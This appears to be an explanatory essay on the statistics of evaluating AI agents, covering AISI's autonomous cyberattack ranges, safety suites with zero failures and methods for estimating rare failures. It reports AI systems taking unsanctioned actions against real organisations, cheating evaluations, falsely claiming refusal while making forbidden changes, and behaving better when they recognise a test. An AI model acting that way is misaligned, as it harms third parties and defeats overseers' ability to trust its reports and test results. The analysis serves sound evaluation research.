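Milestone estimates may be close to the true success rate on easier tasks but far too low on harder ones. In the ten-task experiment, nine tasks had milestone estimates of 18% or more, and their success rates under outcome grading were about 1.3 times the estimates on average. On the hardest task, the estimate was 0.1%, but the agent succeeded in three of 100 runs, about 30 times as often. Three successes are few, but even the lower end of their 95% interval, 0.6%, is six times the estimate. Multiplying the hardest task's estimate by the 1.3 from the other nine would still have left it far too low. The validation tasks should therefore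 cover a range of difficulty, so that the evaluator can see whether the discrepancy grows as success becomes rarer. If it does, the milestone estimate for a task that no complete run has solved covers only success by the prescribed route, and it can't serve as an upper limit on the agent's success rate.

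## Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

Complete runs avoid the assumptions of the milestone method, but on very long tasks an evaluator can usually complete only a few. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faces this limit when it measures whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack by itself. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

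The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI notes that these simulated networks, which it calls "ranges", currently have no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. A completed attempt is therefore evidence only about weakly defended networks.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completions of The Last Ones, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. That later version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a second range, which involves industrial control systems.

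| Model | Range | Completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

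### Exact intervals

When the agent fails all ten attempts, the bell-curve formula gives a confidence interval of zero width at 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed.

An exact binomial interval instead asks which true success rates are compatible with the count. If each of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of exactly $j$ successes is $\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$. For three successes in ten runs, the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which three or fewer would:

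$$\sum_{j=3}^{10}\binom{10}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{10-j} = 0.025 \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{10}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{10-j} = 0.025$$

The solutions are 6.7% and 65.2%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 8) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 7) gives the upper. For $x$ successes in $n$ runs, the last two arguments are $x$ and $n-x+1$ for the lower limit, and $x+1$ and $n-x$ for the upper.

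These intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee often makes them somewhat wider than necessary, but most of their width here comes from the small number of runs. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 21%–40%.

Each of these rates applies only at the token limit where it was measured. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for three of the five models compared on The Last Ones. Some older models in AISI's April chart had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five up to the full limit. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%.

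### Three completions against six

Between April and May, Mythos Preview's successes in ten attempts rose from three to six. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a difference between two equally capable checkpoints. With the total fixed at nine successes in 20 runs, there are 184,756 ways to assign ten of the runs to the newer checkpoint. In 34,166 of them, or 18.5%, the newer checkpoint gets at least six successes. The older one gets at least six equally often, so the two-sided p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction, is 0.37.

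The counts are thus compatible with no improvement or a very large one, because ten runs per checkpoint give the test little power. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, it would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. With three completions by the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed nine for a significant difference, since eight gives p = 0.07.

To plan a better comparison, the power formula for averages needs a small change, because the variance of a success-or-failure outcome depends on its rate. With true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average $\bar{p}$, the number of runs per model for 80% power is

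$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The first square root describes the spread if the two rates are equal, which sets the threshold for significance, and the second describes it if they differ. For rates of 30% and 60%,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.704 + 0.84 \times 0.671)^2}{0.3^2} = 42$$

Fisher's test is stricter than the bell-curve test behind this formula and needs about 49 runs per checkpoint. At up to 100 million tokens per run, 42 runs of each of the two checkpoints could use 8.4 billion tokens.

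The second range, Cooling Tower, adds some evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, because the April checkpoint never completed it. The newer checkpoint accounts for nine of the 12 completions on the two ranges. If the April checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, applying Fisher's method within each range and combining the results gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but inconclusive.

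Equal counts are also weak evidence of equal ability. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint each completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but the 95% interval for the difference between their true success rates runs from roughly −40 to +40 percentage points.

### Can it ever, and how often

A safety evaluator may want to know whether an agent can complete the attack at all, or how often it does so. One genuine success shows that the agent can complete the attack under the tested conditions. It gives only a rough estimate of how often, because one success in ten runs is compatible with any true rate from 0.3% to 45%.

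Failures don't settle the first question in the same way, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The table gives the probability that an agent never succeeds in a given number of attempts.

| True success rate | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | less than 0.01% |

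This matters because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 10% success rate has a 96% chance of completing the attack at least once in 30 attempts, but about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten of AISI's. Mythos Preview first completed Cooling Tower in May, but that doesn't prove that the April checkpoint was unable to do it.

McFadyen and colleagues separate the two questions in their analysis of six other benchmarks. A task is within a model's "reach" if at least two runs solve it, and "reliability" is the share of runs that solve a task within reach. They require two successes to rule out lucky results. But a lucky success counts when the question is whether the agent can ever do something dangerous. With five runs, a model with a true success rate of 10% succeeds at least once 41% of the time but at least twice only 8% of the time, so requiring two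 successes would miss most of these cases.

The rule also makes models look more reliable on hard tasks than they are. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time. When it passes the threshold of two successes in five runs, its observed success rate averages 48%, because the threshold excludes results with zero or one success. An evaluator could avoid this by using one set of runs to decide which tasks the model can solve and a new set to estimate its success rates.

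Examining how an agent succeeded is a better safeguard against false successes than requiring two successes. An agent that exploits the same fault in a test twice would meet that requirement without having the capability being tested. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Counting steps

Runs that stop at step 3 and step 30 both count as failures, but they are very different evidence about an agent. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for the first Mythos checkpoint and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. This score is most useful when no model finishes, because completion counts of zero can't distinguish the models. It can also support a comparison based on completion counts. A chart reproduced by The Decoder shows both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview at around 22 steps.

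The steps of one attempt are not independent, however, because an agent that gets stuck early usually can't try the later ones. Treating the 320 possible steps in ten attempts as independent would give Mythos Preview's average a standard error of 0.8 steps.

The published numbers are enough to show that this is far too small. Three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Even if all seven had stopped at the same point, the standard deviation across attempts would be

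$$\sqrt{\frac{3(32-22)^2 + 7(17.7-22)^2}{9}} = 6.9$$

and the standard error would be $6.9/\sqrt{10}$, or 2.2 steps. Any variation among the seven would make it larger. If Opus's attempts varied as much, reliably detecting a gap of six steps would take about 21 attempts per model. AISI's chart shades the range from the lowest to the highest attempt, which shows the spread but is not a confidence interval.

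Converting an average number of steps into a probability of finishing also requires an assumption about the difficulty of each step. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of 95.3% per step, and the agent would complete all 32 steps in $0.953^{32}$, or about 21%, of attempts. An agent that always passes the first 16 steps and never the 17th has the same average but no chance of finishing. Opus's ten failures are compatible with either case.

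Counting steps also assumes that each step is the same amount of progress and that the listed steps are the only route. Where an agent gets stuck can matter more than how far it got on average. On Cooling Tower, the April checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so AISI cautioned that the result didn't necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. More attempts from the start would mostly get stuck in the same place. An evaluator could test the later sections by starting the agent past that point, though this has the drawbacks of prepared milestones.

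### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. AISI had allowed the agents to access the open internet, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

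The 19 actions occurred in only ten runs. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Exact 95% interval for the share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
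| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 4% to 15% |

Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) contained at least one such action. One run can contribute several actions, so dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives an average of 0.156 actions per run. Treating this as a proportion of 15.6% would give an invalid interval of about 10% to 23%. AISI reports that the cases clustered into a few connected behaviours and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. Once an agent has decided to influence a project from outside, its later actions follow from that decision, much as one early email can affect every later week of a simulated business.

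An evaluator may still want the average number of actions per run, perhaps because each action can do damage. The evaluator should then calculate the standard error from the 122 run totals, most of which are zero. Treating the 19 actions as independent events would give a standard error of $\sqrt{19}/122$, or 3.6 actions per 100 runs. Using run totals gives 4.8 if Mythos 5's 17 actions were spread as evenly as possible over its nine runs, and 7.8 if one run had nine actions and the other eight had one each.

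Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If five of the ten runs went wrong only because of this material, the share in which an agent started such behaviour on its own would be 5/122, or 4.1%, barely inside the exact interval of 4% to 15%. That interval assumes independent runs, so it understates the uncertainty.

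The same problem affects the comparison between models. Fisher's test on 9 of 43 runs against 1 of 35 gives p = 0.02, but several of the nine Mythos runs may have influenced each other. Some misconfigured prompts also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. If one model received more of these prompts, they could explain part of the difference. A cleaner comparison would give the models the same prompts equally often and block every channel through which one run can reach another. AISI is adding finer network controls to its ranges for security reasons, and these could also make runs more independent.

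None of this weakens the finding that such behaviour can occur, because one well-documented run is enough to show that. In its report, AISI similarly calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" but declines to estimate how likely it is elsewhere. The 8.2% comes from a mixture of seven models, tested under unusually permissive settings and with some faulty prompts, so it can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

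### When to stop

Ten attempts can be a sensible limit if the decision depends only on whether the agent can complete the attack. If one success is enough to require stronger safeguards, runs after the first success won't change the decision. An evaluator who stops at the first success, with a maximum of ten runs, needs 3.2 runs on average for an agent with a true success rate of 30%.

Stopping at the first success, however, makes the observed success rate too high on average. A success on the first attempt gives a rate of 100%, and one on the second gives 50%. For the same agent, the observed rate would average 51% instead of 30%. Evaluators should therefore decide before the first run whether they need to know how often the agent succeeds or only whether it can, and run a fixed number of further attempts if they need the rate.

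Other stopping rules are based on precision. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task once the interval of plausible success rates is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs. These reductions depend on planning many runs. The underlying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, obtained them with 200 items repeated ten times each, and a plan of ten runs on one range leaves much less to cut. AISI warns that stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, and optstop requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%.

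The main reason to stop after ten failures is cost. An agent with a 10% success rate needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so an evaluator who wants to detect such an agent should plan up to 19 more attempts, which could use 1.9 billion tokens. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can report that the agent failed ten times and that success rates of up to 31% remain plausible, but cannot report that the agent lacks the capability.

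## Safety suites that record no failures

A safety suite is a set of prompts or scenarios that might lead a model to do something harmful. Developers often report that their model completed one with no harmful outcomes. Harmful outcomes could still occur at some unknown rate, just as a cyberattack could still succeed after ten failed attempts, but much lower rates matter for safety. An agent that handles millions of requests can do a lot of harm at a failure rate of 0.1%, and a few hundred runs will usually produce no failures at that rate.

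### The rule of three

If each of $n$ independent runs fails with probability $p$, all $n$ are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a small probability α:

$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

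Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a one-sided bound, meaning the whole 5% error is on one side. The exact intervals for the cyber tests allowed 2.5% on each side. This changes the 3 to 3.7 and raises the exact upper bound for ten runs from 26% to 31%.

For several numbers of failure-free trials, the table gives the bound, the number of failures it would allow in a million uses, and the probability that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have no failures in that many trials.

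| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million uses | Chance of missing a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 | 90% |
| 313 | 0.95% | 9,500 | 73% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0% |

StrongREJECT and AdvBench, two well-known suites of harmful requests, have 313 and 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what these and six other suites can establish. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of recording no failures below 5%. Seven of the eight suites are that large. For a failure rate of 0.1%, a suite needs about 3,000 prompts, but the largest has 2,100.

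Even a very low failure rate can mean regular failures in wide use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that fails once in a million queries, and receives a million queries a day, will fail about once a day on average. The probability of at least one failure on any given day is 63%.

Comparing two models takes more runs than bounding one. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% with 80% power, the formula used for the two Mythos checkpoints gives

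$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.1719 + 0.84 \times 0.1718)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

runs of each model. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the kind of improvement a developer might want to announce, takes about 4,670. A suite of 520 prompts can therefore be large enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 1% but far too small to show that it is safer than its predecessor.

### More runs or more scenarios

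Suppose an agent goes through 100 scenarios 30 times each without a failure. The upper bound on its average failure rate across those 100 scenarios is then 0.1%, based on all 3,000 runs. The bound holds even if some scenarios are riskier than others, because for a given average rate, zero failures is most likely when all the scenarios have the same rate.

For conclusions about scenarios in general, the sample size is 100. If the evaluator drew the scenarios at random, the agent would fail at least once in 30 runs on fewer than 3% of all scenarios. The share on which it can fail at all may be larger, because a scenario with a 1% failure rate has a 74% chance of producing no failures in 30 runs. Up to 11% of scenarios could have that failure rate. The average failure rate over all scenarios could be as high as 3%, because the agent might fail every time on 3% of them. Running 3,000 different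 scenarios once each without a failure would lower that bound to 0.1%.

The choice of unit of analysis can more than double a published bound. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examined whether coding agents' patches still pass their tests when the tests run in a different configuration. None of 59 patches failed. If the patches are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.95%. But the patches came from only 25 tasks, and the upper bound on the share of tasks with a failure is 11.29%.

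Prompts in a suite also fall into groups, because authors write many of them from the same templates. If 520 prompts form groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's formula gives a design effect of 3.4. The suite then provides about as much information as 150 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. The evaluator can't estimate this correlation from a run with no failures, so it has to come from other models that fail on the suite.

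Repeats are still useful when an agent fails only occasionally on the same task. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business-software tasks, 2,128 runs in total, and compared the database before and after each run to find irreversible, unauthorised changes. No model did such damage in every run of any task. Among the four models in the development group, 13 model-task pairs produced damage at least once, and a single run of such a pair was clean 80% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because pairs that very rarely do damage may have done none in 8 or 16 runs and so been left out of the 13.

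Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs on one task and in none of its runs on the other 19. Most of those 19 tasks had only eight runs each. Eight runs without damage are compatible with a damage rate of up to 31%. Even if a task were as risky as the one where damage occurred, eight runs would show no damage about a quarter of the time.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 110 workplace tasks. The requests are harmless, but a careless agent could, for example, reveal an employee's resignation in a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra avoided unsafe actions in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%.

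Five clean attempts are weak evidence that an agent is safe on a task. An agent with a 5% failure rate passes all five 77% of the time, and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after five clean attempts is 45%. The share of tasks with five clean attempts also doesn't determine how often an agent acts unsafely. Astra had 80 clean tasks and 30 with at least one violation. Those 30 tasks could include 30 to 150 of the 550 attempts as unsafe, so Astra's rate of unsafe attempts could be between 5.5% and 27.3%. Li and colleagues say that the measure shows consistency, not the likelihood of an unsafe action.

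Treating the 400 attempts on Astra's 80 clean tasks as a record without failures would also be wrong, because the tasks were selected for being clean. The results don't estimate how often these models act unsafely at work either, because the tasks grew out of an initial set on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in two of three runs.

### What developers report

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, audited zero or near-zero results in safety documents from eight developers, dated from January 2025 to August 2026. Three of the selected results came with a count, all from tests of dangerous or sensitive capabilities, where the concern is that the model succeeds. The table adds the upper bounds from the rule above.

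| Model | Reported result | Bound on success rate per attempt | Bound on share of such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs of one task | 26% | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 tasks, 30 attempts each | 2.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges, 5 to 30 attempts each | 0.8% to 4.5% | 21% |

OpenAI counted runs, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind counted tasks and gave the model several attempts at each. Reading "0 of 4" as four attempts would understate how hard the evaluators tried, but treating all 120 attempts as independent would overstate the evidence about reverse engineering in general. The figures in the last column are valid only if the tasks are a random sample of their kind, which is doubtful for sets this small.

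The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft didn't include the number of trials. Microsoft reported a 0% defect rate for self-harm content, but without the number of trials or the rounding rule, readers can't tell whether there were any failures. Four failures in 1,000 trials would also be 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent. Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral in the 50 news posts he searched.

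These examples don't show how common such reporting is, because for each developer Singh prioritized the earliest qualifying document that had a count and a zero or near-zero result. A developer that left out the denominator in one claim may have given it elsewhere.

Kaur found a related ambiguity in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The card reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt. It doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

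### From the test to deployment

The bound covers only failures that the grader can detect. If the grader catches a fraction $s$ of all failures, a clean record limits $s \times p$, so the bound on $p$ is about $3/(sn)$. With $s$ at 50%, 3,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. In Khurdi's experiment, one family of models made the forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A grader reading only the transcripts would have recorded those runs as safe, because the damage showed only in the database. The evaluator can measure $s$ by giving the grader runs known to contain failures.

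The test prompts also have to resemble the requests the agent will receive. Suppose 3,000 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for requests like those in the suite, but 1% of requests in deployment are of a kind the suite lacks, and the agent fails on 20% of those. These requests alone add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or 2,000 failures per million uses. More runs of the same suite would tighten the 0.1% bound but would not detect these failures.

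Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench suites with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This shows that the suites don't represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks, which their designers meant them to represent. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

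Attackers also make a suite's failure rate a poor guide to the rate in deployment, because they search for requests that work. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a suite of 3,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds that prompt can send it thousands of times and share it with others, so it is no longer rare in deployment. Singh proves, more generally, that no finite test can rule out an adversary who waits until the system has passed before interfering with it.

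An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending-machine simulation. If it recognises 90% of the scenarios in a suite and is always careful in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 1% instead of 0.1%, and holds only if the unrecognised scenarios are typical of deployment. If the agent recognises every scenario, the suite gives no bound on its failure rate elsewhere, however many runs it contains.

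### Making failures more frequent

The rule of three implies that testing alone would take an impractical number of trials to rule out very rare failures. Several methods need fewer trials, but each requires an extra assumption.

One approach is to increase the failure rate by a known amount. Angell and colleagues first measured how often five small open models gave harmful answers to the 313 StrongREJECT queries. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each query once, always choosing its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each query 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. I would treat the 74.0% with some caution, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on its own, flag 63% of the queries at least once.

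Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so the researchers altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled from the altered model and gave each answer $x$ a weight to undo the change:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of samples and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. This method, importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

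The evaluator needs access to the model's internals and token probabilities. The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate may be too low. For agents, each run's weight is a product over every token the model generates, so in long runs a few very large weights could dominate the average.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A second method uses queries on which the model came close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate, for each query, the probability $p$ of a harmful response, which can be above zero even if the model has never given one. They then forecast how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many more queries. The method has three steps:

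1. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $S$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

If the line holds, $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has a harm probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a harm probability of about 2%.

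Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with up to 90,000 queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main test of worst-query forecasts, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause a false alarm or misdirect auditing effort.

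In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, a more dangerous error than forecasting too high. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

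The forecast depends on two assumptions. The tail must stay straight beyond the test data, and the test set must include the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If one query in 10,000 is of an unusually risky kind, a test set of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the other queries. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest training the model so that its worst failures become more predictable. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. Such training can help with the shape of the tail, but an evaluator would still have to check that the improvement carries over to kinds of query missing from the training data.

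Applying this method to agents would also take many runs. Jones and colleagues could often compute the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model, but an evaluator would usually have to estimate the probability of an agent's actions from repeated runs. Running each of 1,000 scenarios 100 times takes 100,000 runs, far more than the 3,000 needed to bound the failure rate at 0.1%. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by dropping queries early if they are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest. If no run fails, every estimated probability is zero and the evaluator cannot fit the line.

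### Using prior information

An evaluator may have evidence from before the test. If the prior probability density for the failure rate is proportional to $(1-p)^{b-1}$, the 95% upper bound after $n$ clean runs becomes

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/(n+b)}$$

so the prior counts as $b$ extra clean runs. For example, if an earlier version of the agent completed 2,000 clean runs and the evaluator gives them full weight, 1,000 clean runs of the new version bring the bound to 0.1% instead of 0.3%. This assumes that the old version's record applies fully to the new one, which is hard to defend if the new version has different training or more powerful tools. Giving the old runs half weight would raise the bound to 0.15%.

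Kaur instead compares two possible failure rates, one acceptable and one twice as high. A clean record multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}\right)^n$$

Suppose 520 prompts produce no failures and an evaluator initially gives two possible failure rates equal probability. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.073 and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. In the first comparison, even one failure would favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. These probabilities depend on the starting odds and assume that no other rate is possible.

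By the same calculation, a skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of passive prompts. Suppose a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of passive prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 passive prompts with no failures. However, the evaluator has to know both of the team's success rates, and estimating the rate for unsafe models requires trying the procedure on a model known to be unsafe. A team's campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it sends, because each prompt builds on the replies to the last.

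### Stopping early without cheating

A fixed test that requires 299 runs with no failures can stop at the first failure, since the agent can no longer pass. Testing an agent with a 1% failure rate would then take only 95 runs on average. But adding runs after a failure gives the agent a second chance to pass, which makes a false pass more likely. A fixed test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to keep the chance of wrongly passing such an agent below 5%. If the evaluator instead plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 after a single failure, that chance rises to 7.6%.

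A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after every run. Singh uses a rule that compares an acceptable failure rate $p_0$ with an unacceptable one $q$. Each clean run adds $\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-q}$ to a running total, and each failure subtracts $\ln\frac{q}{p_0}$. The agent passes when the total reaches $\ln(1/\beta)$, where β is the highest acceptable probability of passing an agent whose failure rate is $q$ or more.

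With $p_0 = 0.1\%$, $q = 1\%$ and $\beta = 5\%$, a clean run adds 0.00905 to the running total, a failure subtracts 2.30, and the agent passes when the total reaches 3.00. The earliest possible pass is after 332 clean runs, slightly more than the 299 of the fixed test, and each failure adds 255 to the number of runs needed. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% passes the fixed test only 74% of the time, but is nearly certain to pass the sequential test eventually, after about 445 runs on average.

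The 5% guarantee assumes that an unacceptable agent has at least a 1% chance of failing each run, whatever happened in earlier runs, but the runs don't have to be independent. An agent that is careful for the first 332 runs and careless afterwards violates the 1% assumption, and it would pass at the earliest opportunity.
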